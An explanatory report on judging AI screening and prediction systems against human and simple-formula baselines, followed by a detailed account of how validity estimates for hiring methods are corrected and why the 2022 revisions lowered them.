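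Human performance also depends on time, tools and incentives. *TasteVal* paid 24 experienced researchers to study their field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, gave them the same computing budget and time limit as the AI systems, and barred them from using AI to design experiments. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can build AI agents, had two people attempt each task, with a flexible four-hour limit and an AI coding assistant. Its human baseline therefore measures people working with AI, and two attempts per task are too few to show how much people vary. The AI system trailed the stronger human attempt on most tasks, but neither side was consistently ahead, so here too the result depends on whether the baseline is the best or the average person.

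Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same instructions and tools as the AI system, which suits their purpose of comparing abilities. To measure an incumbent process, though, an assessor should have people work as they normally do, at their usual speed and with their usual information. A test that shows the hypothetical managers only CVs would understate their accuracy if they normally meet applicants, and one that gives them an hour per CV would overstate it if they normally spend five minutes.

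An assessor must also compare the human process and the system on the same cases. In the earliest comparison, published in 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted how prisoners would fare on parole by counting 21 factors in each record. When two prison psychiatrists predicted success, they were right slightly more often than Burgess's method (85% and 80%, against 76%), but when they predicted failure, they were right much less often (30% and 51%, against 69%). The psychiatrists had left an unknown number of doubtful cases undecided, while Burgess's method covered everyone. The comparison would be fair only if the psychiatrists decided every case or if the cases they skipped were left out for both.

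Establishing a reliable baseline takes a lot of data. An assessor comparing the screener's validity of .30 with the managers' .19 in two separate groups of hires would need performance records on more than 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number is smaller if both methods score the same people, but most individual employers would still struggle to reach it.

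## Is beating the current process enough?

An organisation that knows how accurate its current process is could approve any system that is more accurate. Supporters of this rule argue that any improvement helps now, and that a stricter rule can block it. Opponents reply that a system can beat a poor process and still be a poor choice.

### The case for the current process

In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) defend the rule in the sixth of thirteen theses drawn from fifteen years of applying machine learning in government. They argue that a model need not be perfect, only better than what the organisation does now, whether that is a manual rule, a bureaucratic process, an informal bias or nothing at all. They borrow Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", or settling for a good enough option when nobody can find the best one. In public services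 the best option also tends to change, because decisions based on a model affect the people and records it deals with later.

De Unánue and Sobrino give the example of a system that Bauman and colleagues built in 2018 to reduce the number of people in jail before trial. The developers compared it with the rule that court services already used to set priorities, and the system led to a smaller and more equitable jail population. De Unánue and Sobrino argue that a comparison with a theoretical optimum would have given the courts nothing to act on. They also see a political benefit in requiring a comparison with the current process, because it forces an organisation to write down what it does now, which is often embarrassing. Without an explicit baseline, they warn, the demand for a good enough model becomes an "indefinitely movable goalpost".

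Replacing the hypothetical employer's unstructured interviews with the AI screener would raise the average performance of its hires by .15 of a standard deviation, or about 5% more output per person in skilled work. If a stricter gate blocks the screener and the employer keeps its current process, it loses that gain with every intake.

This is a good argument against holding systems to an ideal, but a weaker one against requiring them to beat a better method that the employer could start using next month, such as the structured interview. De Unánue and Sobrino acknowledge that their rule still needs a formal definition of the baseline and of how large an improvement must be to count.

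### Opportunity cost

The screener's gain looks smaller next to what the employer could have had instead.

| Replacement for unstructured interviews | Rise in validity | Gain in performance, in standard deviations | Extra output per hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented AI screener | .11 | .15 | about 5% |
| Structured interview | .23 | .32 | about 10% |

The screener passes a gate based on the current process but delivers less than half of the available gain. It would save the managers' time, but probably not enough to make up the difference. If a structured interview takes one manager two hours, including scoring, interviewing 500 applicants would take 1,000 hours, a little over half a working year. The extra .17 of a standard deviation across 100 hires is worth more than five person-years of output in the first year alone. Even if the spread in output were half as large as Schmidt and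 Hunter estimate, the interviews would still be worth the time.

This opportunity cost arises only if buying the screener keeps the employer from doing something better. The employer could install the screener now and introduce structured interviews next year, or use the screener to choose 200 applicants for structured interviews. But software contracts can last for years, and managers who have just changed their hiring process may not want to change it again. If the contract covers five yearly intakes, the screener's gains add up to 0.77 standard deviations. Waiting a year and then running structured interviews for four intakes yields 1.29.

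### A poor process is easy to beat

Requiring a system only to beat the current process is least demanding where that process is worst. In roughly one workplace in ten, unstructured interviews are no better than a lottery, so even a screener with a validity of .02 would pass, though it would fail at an employer with average interviews. Vendors of weak screeners therefore have a reason to look for employers with poor hiring processes.

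A defender of the rule can reply that a small improvement on a bad process is still an improvement, and that the new system becomes the baseline for the next one. But the new baseline matters only if someone runs the gate again, and an organisation that has just passed has little reason to do so.

### When the bar should be higher or lower

How well a system must perform also depends on its role. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* gives the example of software that detects melanoma. If a hospital uses it instead of dermatologists for the yearly check-ups of high-risk patients, it should outperform the dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, lower performance may be enough. A tool that sorts patients so that specialists see the most likely cases first may also be acceptable even if it performs worse than the existing procedure.

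The same paper's reasons for requiring more than the old procedure achieved include the difficulty of contesting a machine's decision, possible bias, and the resources needed for training. The EU's accuracy requirement leaves developers to weigh such reasons themselves.

Being able to contest a decision matters partly because appeals can correct errors. Suppose managers wrongly reject 100 good applicants in every 1,000, then reverse 20 of those decisions when applicants complain. A screener that wrongly rejects 90 but offers no way to complain makes fewer errors at first, but leaves 90 uncorrected instead of 80. An assessor should therefore compare outcomes after appeals. People may also feel that they are owed a reason for a decision even when it is correct, and accuracy figures don't measure that.

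### Simple rules as rivals

The strongest baseline for an AI system may be a simple sum of a few numbers. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, compares such a sum with the judgements of the committee that admitted psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. Dawes put each student's admissions test score, undergraduate grades and a rating of their college's selectivity on a common scale and added them. The sum correlated at .48 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students, while the committee's judgements correlated at only .19. The .19 figure is based on just 23 students, so the committee's true validity could lie anywhere from about −.24 to .56, but larger studies in the same article point the same way.

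| What was predicted | Typical human judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | .28 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades of 90 students, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades of the same students, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of 111 students | .19 | .48 | .38 |

Exact weights matter less than one might expect, as long as each fact counts in the right direction. If two scores are unrelated, doubling the weight of the first gives a ranking that correlates at .80 with the ranking from doubling the weight of the second. Fitted weights predict less well on new cases than on the cases used to fit them, and Dawes estimated that they need 15 to 20 cases per fact to do better than equal weights. Equal weights predicted better in the grades study, which had 9 students per fact, while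 fitted weights predicted clearly better in the study of psychiatric patients, which had 78 patients per fact. An AI system trained on many relevant records should therefore have an advantage over a simple sum, but one trained on a few hundred hires may have none.

An assessor can usually calculate such a sum from the records already collected for the gate, and a rejected applicant can check the arithmetic.

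The best-known test of this idea involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending and that courts in the United States have used to assess more than a million defendants since 1998. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared it with untrained people recruited online, who read short descriptions of 1,000 real defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. The people's pooled answers were right 67% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). A formula that used only a defendant's age and number of past convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS, which draws on 137 pieces of information.

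Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but they suspected that its design had made people look more accurate than they would be in practice. The original participants had learned after each case whether they were right, which judges rarely do. Almost half of the defendants had also reoffended, so participants could do fairly well without knowing how common reoffending was. Lin and colleagues also tested three sets of cases where reoffending was rarer, and the algorithms did better than people on all of them. On one set, where 11% of defendants were rearrested for a violent crime, people who received no feedback were right 60% of the time, while COMPAS was right 89% of the time, as often as if it had predicted that nobody would be rearrested.

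Rankings are more informative. Using another dataset, Lin and colleagues gave people 15 facts about each offender instead of 5. The half of offenders whom people judged riskiest included 58% of those who reoffended, only slightly more than the 50% expected from a random half. The figure was 74% for the existing assessment tool, the LSI-R, and 80% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

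The rejoinder supports using risk tools over untrained people, but not over simple formulas. The researchers' own formula matched or beat the commercial tools, perhaps partly because they had fitted it to similar local cases. The 2022 review *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* similarly found that logistic regression and more complex methods predict reoffending about equally well. Neither experiment tested judges, so neither shows how the tools compare with the process courts actually used.

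The same pattern appeared in a larger contest, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which researchers used surveys of more than 4,200 families, covering 15 years, to predict six outcomes such as a child's school grades. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that they submitted 160 models, scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The best scores included .23 for material hardship, .19 for grades and .03 for being laid off. The scale is squared, so a score of .23 corresponds to a correlation of roughly .48, which would be excellent for a hiring method.

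The best models only modestly outperformed a regression on four variables chosen by an expert, which is the more telling comparison. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) extended the test to hundreds of outcomes, training thousands of models for each. Most outcomes were hard to predict, and the winning models improved little on an extremely simple benchmark. A system with different data might do better, but its developer would have to show that against the same kind of benchmark.

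### Whether to predict at all

Some critics think that even the best predictor may not deserve approval. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine systems, such as COMPAS, that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They argue that a recurring set of flaws, which are hard to fix technically, cancels out the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. They conclude that any such system should be considered illegitimate by default until its developer explains how it avoids these flaws.

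A good prediction does not guarantee a good decision. A court may correctly predict that a defendant will miss a hearing, but the prediction does not show whether jail, a text reminder or a lift to the courthouse would be the best response. The best alternative to a predictive system may therefore be some other kind of help, which a table of predictive validities would leave out.

This default shifts the burden of proof considerably, and an employer with 500 applicants for 100 jobs must still choose among them. If it rejects the screener, its managers will make the predictions, with some of the same flaws. The argument for the default is stronger where the organisation could help people instead of sorting them.

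### When a better system is a bad choice for the person approving it

A system may not be adopted even if it beats the current process. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025), of the research organisation MITRE, model a medical practice deciding whether its clinicians should use AI to read scans for cancer. All of their numbers are illustrative.

In the model, 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer. Clinicians working alone find 145 of those cancers and raise 180 false alarms. With the AI, they find 160 and raise 160 false alarms. The practice values a cancer found at 2, a cancer missed at −10, a correct all-clear at 1 and a false alarm at −1. Multiplying each value by its frequency gives an average of 0.18 per patient without the AI and 0.40 with it, so outcomes are clearly better with the AI.

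Lehner and Yeo then add the praise or blame that follows when somebody notices that the AI changed a decision. If a review finds that the clinician would have caught a cancer without the AI, the finding could lead to an ethics complaint and a lawsuit, so they count it as a loss of 30. The last column of the table is the product of frequency, value and the chance of being noticed.

| What the AI changes | Patients per 1,000 | Extra value if noticed | Chance of being noticed | Effect per patient |
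|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a cancer the clinician would have missed | 25 | +5 | 1% | +.001 |
| Misses a cancer the clinician would have found | 10 | −30 | 80% | −.240 |
| Avoids a false alarm | 90 | +5 | 1% | +.005 |
| Causes a false alarm | 70 | −2 | 10% | −.014 |

The effects add up to −.248, which cuts the AI's value to the practice from .400 to .152, below the .18 the practice gets without the AI. A self-interested practice would therefore rationally reject the AI, even though it finds more cancers. This result comes almost entirely from people reviewing missed cancers but not correct diagnoses.

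The margin is narrow. The verdict would flip if reviewers noticed 70% of the AI's distinctive misses instead of 80%, or if people noticed about a quarter of the cancers that only the AI caught. Lehner and Yeo also find that how clinicians use the system can reverse the result. If the AI may confirm a cancer but never clear a patient on its own, the blame nearly disappears and both patients and the practice benefit. Patients gain somewhat less, however, than they would if the AI could do both.

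Lehner and Yeo open with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In September 2023 Cruise published a comparison in which its cars caused 94% fewer accidents than human ride-hail drivers. About a week later, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and pushed her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California withdrew the company's licence, and GM gave up on robotaxis about a year later. Lehner and Yeo attribute this to an error that no human driver would have made, but the cause is less clear than that because the regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

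Dawes had met the same reaction decades earlier. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a diagnostic formula that had outperformed clinicians, on the grounds that it made "obvious errors".

A gate that exists to protect patients should use .400 and .18 and leave out the blame, because patients gain from the system whatever happens to the practice's reputation. Whoever runs the gate should expect resistance, but could reduce it by keeping records of the errors the system prevents.

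### What would the organisation otherwise do?

A better method is a fair baseline only if the organisation could use it. The hypothetical employer's managers already interview the applicants, so structured interviews would mainly require them to agree on questions and a scoring scale. If there were 50,000 applicants, the realistic baseline would be a short test or a simple score added up from facts on the application form. The employer should not be able to rule out a method just because it would rather not change.

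An employer that runs its own gate decides what happens after a rejection, so it has no good reason to compare the screener only with its current interviews. It can compare all the methods it can afford and choose the best. But an outside regulator may only be able to approve or refuse the screener, and if it refuses, the employer might go back to its old interviews.

The regulator's choice depends on how many employers would improve on their own if refused the screener. Approving it gains .15 of a standard deviation for certain. Refusing it gains .32 at employers that switch to structured interviews and nothing at the rest. Researchers dispute the size of these averages, but if they are right, refusal does better only if more than about 48% of employers switch. This assumes that employers with the screener would never have moved on to something better. More employers might switch if the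 alternative were a simple sum, because it costs so little to try.

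## How is the validity of a selection method estimated?

Figures such as .19 for unstructured interviews and .42 for structured ones come from pooling many small studies and then adjusting the average upwards. The best-known such figure is .51, which Schmidt and Hunter gave in 1998 as the operational validity of tests of general cognitive ability. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traces how it was calculated. The underlying studies found an average correlation of .28 between test scores and job performance. John Hunter's correction for unreliable performance ratings raised this to .36, and his correction for range restriction raised it to .51. The corrections account for nearly half of the published figure.

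### Two kinds of study

A validity study needs each person's score on the selection method and a measure of their job performance. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants, the employer hires some of them, and the researchers collect performance ratings months or years later. In a concurrent study, researchers test people who already do the job and collect their ratings at about the same time.

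A predictive study is closer to real hiring, because the people taking the test want the job. Ideally, the employer would hire every applicant regardless of score, so that researchers could see how the low scorers perform. *GATB Validities* (National Academies Press, 1989), by the expert committee that rejected Hunter's $80 billion estimate, calls this version very rare. The General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) is the test behind both that estimate and the .51.

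Most researchers choose the concurrent design, which is quicker. According to Sackett and colleagues, concurrent studies made up 74% of the studies in a meta-analysis of interviews, 80% of the GATB studies that Hunter used and 98% of those in a meta-analysis of work sample tests, in which applicants do part of the job. The committee found no consistent difference between the observed correlations from the two designs. The design matters more for the corrections, because only a predictive study can record how widely the applicants' scores varied.

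### Pooling small studies

The typical study covers only 40 to 70 employees. If a test's true correlation with ratings is .25, a study of 50 people will usually find something between 0 and .50. According to Schmidt and Hunter, most psychologists from the 1930s until the late 1970s took such differences between studies as evidence that a test's validity depended on subtle features of each workplace, and that every employer therefore needed its own study. Schmidt and Hunter then showed that most of the variation came from chance and flaws in measurement.

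A meta-analysis pools the studies so that the chance errors largely cancel out. SIOP, the professional body for workplace psychologists, describes four steps: define what the analysis covers, collect the correlations, correct them for known flaws and summarise the results. Few studies report the information needed to correct each correlation separately, so analysts often average the correlations first and then correct the average.

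The GATB studies show how much of the variation is due to chance. The table gives the share of studies that found each correlation between the test's cognitive score and performance on the job or in training.

| Observed correlation | All 755 studies | The 33 studies with more than 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| .10 or lower | 17% | 6% |
| .11 to .30 | 52% | 85% |
| Above .30 | 31% | 9% |

Some differences between studies remain after allowing for chance. In the 264 most recent studies, the correlations had a standard deviation of .13, and the committee estimated that it would be .07 if every study were very large. Pooling also can't remove a flaw that lowers the correlation in nearly every study, so analysts correct for such flaws.

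### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Random error in supervisors' ratings lowers the correlation just as noise in a screener's scores does, multiplying it by the square root of the reliability. Dividing by that square root reverses the effect:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the ratings)

Researchers usually estimate the reliability of supervisors' ratings from how closely two supervisors agree about the same employees. If the reliability is .60, the correction divides every correlation by its square root, .775, which raises the correlation by 29%.

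Operational validity includes no correction for measurement error in the selection method itself. Employers have to hire on scores that contain this error, so correcting for it would overstate how well the method predicts performance in practice.

### Correcting for range restriction

Suppose the hypothetical employer hires the top 20% strictly by screener score. If scores follow a bell curve, the scores of the 100 people hired would be only .47 times as spread out as those of all 500 applicants. The screener's validity would therefore fall from .30 among all applicants to about .15 among those hired, and unreliable ratings would reduce it further, to about .11. With 100 hires, the employer could not distinguish a validity of .11 from chance, even though the screener's validity among all applicants is still .30.

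The correction uses data on the people hired to estimate validity among all applicants. It assumes that performance rises with scores in a straight line and that individuals vary around that line by the same amount at every score. If so, hiring only high scorers removes part of the line but doesn't change its slope or the scatter around it.

Let r be the correlation among the people hired, and measure performance in standard deviations for that group. The scores then account for a spread of r in performance, and the scatter around the line has a spread of √(1 − r²). Among the applicants, scores are U times as spread out, where U is 1 divided by the u-ratio. Scores therefore account for a spread of U × r, while the scatter stays the same. Spreads from unrelated sources combine through their squares, so the total spread of performance among applicants is √(U²r² + 1 − r²), which is the same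 as √(1 + (U² − 1)r²). The correlation among applicants is the part due to scores divided by the total:

corrected correlation = U × r ÷ √(1 + (U² − 1)r²)

Psychologists call this formula Thorndike's Case 2. *Correct correlations for restriction of range*, a help page for the statistical software R, gives an equivalent version.

### A worked example

The older GATB studies, on which Hunter relied, found an average correlation of .25 for the cognitive score. With a rating reliability of .60, the first correction gives .25 ÷ .775, or .32. The second correction depends on the u-ratio.

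| Step | u-ratio of .86 | u-ratio of .67 |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1.16 | 1.49 |
| U × r | .38 | .48 |
| √(1 + (U² − 1)r²) | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Corrected correlation | .37 | .45 |

The reliability correction comes first because the .60 reliability applies to ratings of people already hired. If the corrections were made in the reverse order, the second column would end at .46.

Both u-ratios come from research on this test. Hunter's average was .67. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) reports that Berry and colleagues later estimated ratios of .85 to .89 for three ethnic groups. For an employer hiring the top 20%, the difference between a validity of .37 and one of .45 amounts to about a tenth of a standard deviation in performance.

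### Direct and indirect restriction

Restriction is direct when the employer selects people on the scores under study, as in the screener example, and indirect when the employer selects them on something else related to those scores. In a concurrent study, for instance, managers may have hired everyone through interviews years before a researcher gave them an ability test. The interviews would have filtered out some people with low ability, but only to the extent that interview ratings correlate with ability.

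Indirect restriction usually narrows the spread of scores much less than direct restriction does. Sackett and colleagues calculate that hiring the top half of applicants directly on a test cuts the spread of its scores to .60 of the applicants' spread. Hiring the top 30% on another method that correlates at .50 with the test cuts it only to .90, and they found no correlations much above .50 between different kinds of method. For the invented employer, unstructured interviews that correlate at .38 with an ability test would leave the spread of ability at about .94. The spread can narrow much more when the new method is a version of the one the employer already used, such as a game-based ability test given to people hired on a written one.

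The formula above corrects for direct restriction. The traditional correction for indirect restriction requires data on the method that the employer actually used, which researchers rarely have. In 2006, Hunter, Schmidt and colleagues published a correction that doesn't need those data. They reasoned that indirect selection acts on the stable part of a person's test score, not its random error, so the u-ratio of the observed scores understates how much the stable part has narrowed. A given u-ratio therefore requires a larger correction, although indirect selection seldom produces a low u-ratio. Salgado and Moscoso report that a 2008 reanalysis applied this method to Hunter's figures and raised the validity of cognitive tests for jobs of medium complexity from .50 to .62.

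### Borrowing a correction

Both kinds of correction need the spread of the applicants' scores, which most studies lack. Concurrent studies never test the applicants, and some predictive studies don't report the spread. Analysts therefore average the u-ratios from the studies that have them and apply that average to the rest. The interview validities in Schmidt and Hunter's article come from a meta-analysis that had u-ratios for 14 of 245 studies. Applying the average to the other studies is sound if those 14 are effectively a random sample of the 245. Sackett and colleagues argue that such samples are usually far from random, and their argument is the main reason many validity estimates have fallen since 2022.

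Analysts have other ways to fill the gap:

- Some convert an employer's hiring rate into a u-ratio, on the assumption that the method under study alone decided who was hired. At 174 American colleges, an average offer rate of 62% would imply a U of 1.54 for SAT admissions test scores, but the actual average was 1.2.
- Others use the spread that a test's publisher reports for a large reference group. For personality tests, this gave a U of 1.10.
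- One meta-analysis of job knowledge tests took its values from an earlier paper, which had made them up to show how the calculation works.

None of the GATB studies recorded the spread of applicants' scores, so Hunter treated the whole workforce as the applicant pool for every job. He combined the average spread within jobs with the differences between jobs, and estimated the workforce's spread at about 61 points on the cognitive score. The spread within a typical job was about two-thirds of that.

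The committee made no correction for range restriction. It doubted that the whole workforce applies for every job, because people tend to apply for jobs that suit them. A 1994 study found that applicants for particular jobs were on average only about 10% less varied than the workforce, so the assumption that everyone applies probably explains a small part of the disagreement. The data also matter. Salgado and Moscoso applied Hunter's method to 467 reports on the test and got average u-ratios of .71 to .78 for studies that used supervisors' ratings. A ratio of .77 would give .40 in the worked example.

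### How reliable are supervisors' ratings?

Researchers also disagree about the first correction. For many years, the usual estimate of agreement between supervisors was about .52. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* cites three earlier studies for that figure, including a 1996 meta-analysis by Viswesvaran and colleagues. Hunter assumed .60 for the GATB studies, but the committee thought the evidence for that weak and preferred a cautious .80. Most of the GATB studies that measured reliability asked the same supervisor to rate people twice, about two weeks apart, which gave an average reliability of .86. That is probably too high, because supervisors may remember their first ratings.

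Two newer estimates fall in between. Salgado and Moscoso found an average reliability of .70 across 39 GATB studies that compared ratings from different people. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pools 132 samples and reports .65 overall, .57 for managers and .68 for other employees. It recommends that researchers use an estimate specific to the job instead of one overall average.

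The table applies these possibilities to the observed correlation of .25.

| Reliability of ratings | No range restriction | u-ratio of .86 | u-ratio of .67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .52 | .35 | .39 | .48 |
| .60 | .32 | .37 | .45 |
| .70 | .30 | .34 | .42 |
| .80 | .28 | .32 | .40 |

Some researchers reject agreement between supervisors as a measure of reliability. They argue that two supervisors may disagree because each sees different parts of an employee's work, and that such disagreement is not random error. Sackett and colleagues call this a minority position and measure reliability by agreement between supervisors.

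The choice of reliability can also create a false difference between methods. Two methods with the same observed correlation of .25 would have estimated validities of .35 and .32 if one analyst assumed a reliability of .52 and another assumed .60. To avoid this, Sackett and colleagues use .60 wherever a meta-analysis took its reliability figure from another source.

### Schmidt and Hunter's table

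In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter summarised 85 years of research on 19 selection methods. They collected the results of existing meta-analyses instead of pooling the original studies again, and estimated how well each method would work alongside a cognitive test. The table shows some of their main figures for overall job performance.

| Method | Validity alone | Validity with a cognitive test |
|---|---|---|
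| Work sample test | .54 | .63 |
| Cognitive test | .51 | – |
| Structured interview | .51 | .63 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .58 |
| Integrity test | .41 | .65 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .55 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .54 |
| Years of education | .10 | .52 |
| Handwriting analysis | .02 | .51 |

Integrity tests, which screen for behaviour such as theft, have only moderate validity alone but add the most to a cognitive test, because their scores are unrelated to cognitive ability. When two tests' scores are unrelated, their combined validity is the square root of the sum of their squared validities, which here is √(.51² + .41²), or .65.

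The validities in the table rest on uneven evidence. The .51 for cognitive tests applies to jobs of medium complexity, which make up 62% of US jobs. The figure is .58 for professional and managerial jobs and .23 for completely unskilled ones. The .38 for unstructured interviews comes from only 9 of the 39 available results, those where supervisors had rated employees purely for research. All 39 give .33. Schmidt and Hunter also could not correct the work sample or job knowledge figures for range restriction. The table gives .54 for work sample tests and .51 for cognitive tests, but without that correction the cognitive test figure would be .36.

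The article was still very useful to employers because it put 19 methods on one scale, gave a formula for turning validity into money, and let them choose a method without running a study. It also recommended starting with cognitive tests, which were cheap, suited any job and had thousands of studies behind them. Murphy writes in *Interpreting validity evidence* (2023) that for almost 25 years the field widely accepted this work's conclusions that cognitive tests account for over 25% of the variation in job performance and were likely to be the starting point for most selection systems. The 25% comes from squaring the corrected validity of .51, whereas squaring the observed validity of .28 gives 8%.

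## Why have the estimates fallen, and who disputes it?

In 2022 Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers, themselves included, had for decades corrected most validity figures too far upwards. Their revised estimates cut the validity of cognitive tests from .51 to .31 and ranked structured interviews highest. Several prominent researchers reject the revision, especially for cognitive tests.

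### The argument step by step

Sackett and colleagues accept the correction formulas. They object to taking a correction from one kind of study and applying it to another.

Concurrent studies never test the applicants, so the u-ratios that analysts average come from predictive studies. In many of those, the employer hired people partly on the test, which narrows the range of their scores considerably.

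In a concurrent study, the employer almost certainly hired people by some method other than the test, so the restriction is indirect and usually slight. The table gives the u-ratio that the standard formulas produce for a test without measurement error.

| Correlation between the test and the method the employer used | Employer hires top 50% | Top 30% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .97 | .97 | .96 |
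| .50 | .92 | .90 | .89 |
| .70 | .83 | .80 | .77 |
| .90 | .70 | .64 | .57 |
| 1.00 (the employer used the test itself) | .60 | .51 | .41 |

Sackett and colleagues place nearly all concurrent studies in the top two rows because different kinds of selection methods rarely correlate above .50. Random error in the test scores weakens the effect further. If the correlation is .50 and the employer hires the top 30%, the ratio is .90 for a perfectly reliable test and .92 for one with a reliability of .80.

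About 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses are concurrent, so analysts took a large correction from the minority of studies that needed it and applied it to every study.

A hypothetical set of 100 studies shows how much this can matter. Suppose the test's validity among applicants is .40 everywhere and every employer measures performance perfectly. In 20 predictive studies, hiring on the test cuts the spread of scores to .62 of the applicants' spread, which lowers the correlation to .26. In the other 80 studies, which are concurrent, the spread falls only to .95 and the correlation is .38. The average correlation across all 100 is .36. Correcting that average with the predictive studies' ratio of .62 gives .53, far above the true .40. Making no correction gives a closer estimate, .36, and correcting only the predictive studies gives .39.

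Two meta-analyses of cognitive tests followed the pattern. Salgado and colleagues collected 120 European studies in 2003 and had range restriction ratios for 20 of them, averaging about .62, although 78% of the studies covered current employees. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised the average correlation from .29 to .40, and correcting for range restriction raised it to .62. In a British meta-analysis by Bertua and colleagues, the same corrections raised the average from .22 to .48.

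Huffcutt and colleagues treated concurrent studies separately in their 2014 meta-analysis of interviews, but they had no data on how the employers had originally hired. They assumed every employer had kept the top half of applicants on an ability test and then hired the best tenth of those after an interview, or 5% of applicants overall. Their ratio for the predictive studies implied that employers hired about half of applicants. Their corrections raised the validity of structured interviews from .36 to .70.

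### Leaving the correction out

An analyst who knows that a correction is too large can use it anyway, leave it out, or gather the data for a better one, which may take years. Sackett and colleagues left the correction out wherever they lacked data that fitted the studies, because they preferred a small underestimate to a large overestimate. Where the data did fit, they made the correction. They even raised the published estimate for 23 predictive studies of integrity tests, from .41 to .44.

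A deliberately conservative estimate is still biased, so the size of the likely error matters. Sackett and colleagues describe the most range restriction they think concurrent studies could plausibly have on average. In their scenario, every employer hired the top 5% on a method that correlated at .50 with the new test, and the new test has a reliability of .80. Correcting for this restriction with the 2006 method for indirect restriction would raise the estimate for cognitive tests from .31 to about .35.

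### The old and new figures

The 2022 estimates also draw on newer studies, so the range correction explains only part of the change. The middle column of the table shows the estimates with only that correction changed, using the same studies that Schmidt and Hunter relied on in 1998.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Only the range correction changed | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .37 | .42 |
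| Job knowledge test | .48 | .48 | .40 |
| Work sample test | .54 | .54 | .33 |
| Cognitive test | .51 | .36 | .31 |
| Integrity test | .41 | .44 | .31 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .27 | .19 |

The range correction accounts for .15 of the .20 fall in the estimate for cognitive tests. The rest comes from using other studies and from covering all jobs instead of only those of medium complexity. The estimate for structured interviews fell by .14 because of the correction, then rose by .05 because Huffcutt's newer studies found higher correlations.

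The estimate for work samples fell because Sackett and colleagues replaced a 1974 review with a 2005 meta-analysis of 54 studies, which found a much lower average. Range restriction played no part, because the 1998 figure included no correction for it. The figure for integrity tests is the least certain in the table. It averages two meta-analyses of about 7,000 people each, which gave .44 and .18, and a 2012 attempt to explain the difference failed.

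Some estimates rose, including the one for biographical questionnaires that employers score with weights fitted to data, which went from .35 to .38. In 2023 Sackett and colleagues raised their own figure for assessment centres, where candidates work through simulated tasks, from .29 to .33. Employers mostly use these centres for managers, and supervisors agree less about managers' performance than about other workers', so the reliability correction should be larger.

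The revision makes less difference to employers who combine several methods. Across every combination of one to five common methods, average validity fell from .51 to .47. But cognitive tests now add much less to a combination. Giving the cognitive test no weight in a set of six methods cut combined validity from .66 to .46 under the old estimates, but cuts it only from .61 to .56 under the new ones. This matters because cognitive tests also show the largest average gap between Black and White applicants of any method that Sackett and colleagues list, .79 of a standard deviation, compared with .23 for structured interviews.

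Many colleagues accepted the argument quickly. One of the journal's reviewers asked why nobody had published it 40 years earlier, and practitioners said the lower figures matched what they found in their own workplaces. SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* calls the case against across-the-board corrections convincing. Frank Schmidt, whose work the argument challenged, died in 2021 before he could see it.

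### Are concurrent studies really less restricted?

Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran dispute that hiring narrowed test scores much more in predictive studies than in concurrent ones. If it had, they argue, predictive studies of cognitive tests should find lower correlations, but the two kinds of study find similar correlations before any correction. Cucina and Hayes make the same point in *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring* (2023), citing a 1980 meta-analysis that found .23 for predictive studies and .21 for concurrent ones. Sackett, Berry and colleagues answered Ones and Viswesvaran's critique, among others, at length in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* (2023).

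Sackett and colleagues answer that "predictive" covers two situations. In some studies the employer hired on the test, while in others the researchers tested applicants and kept the scores from the employer. Only hiring on the test narrows the scores sharply, and the 1980 meta-analysis did not separate the two. A 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and colleagues did, and found these average correlations for cognitive tests:

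| Design | Observed validity |
|---|---|
| Concurrent | .34 |
| Predictive, employer did not use the test | .30 |
| Predictive, employer used the test to hire | .26 |

Two of the critics, In-Sue Oh and Huy Le, had joined Jorge Mendoza in citing this work as evidence that the designs give equivalent results. They quoted half of a sentence and left out the other half, in which Schmitt and colleagues reported that both designs give higher correlations than predictive studies in which the employer uses the test.

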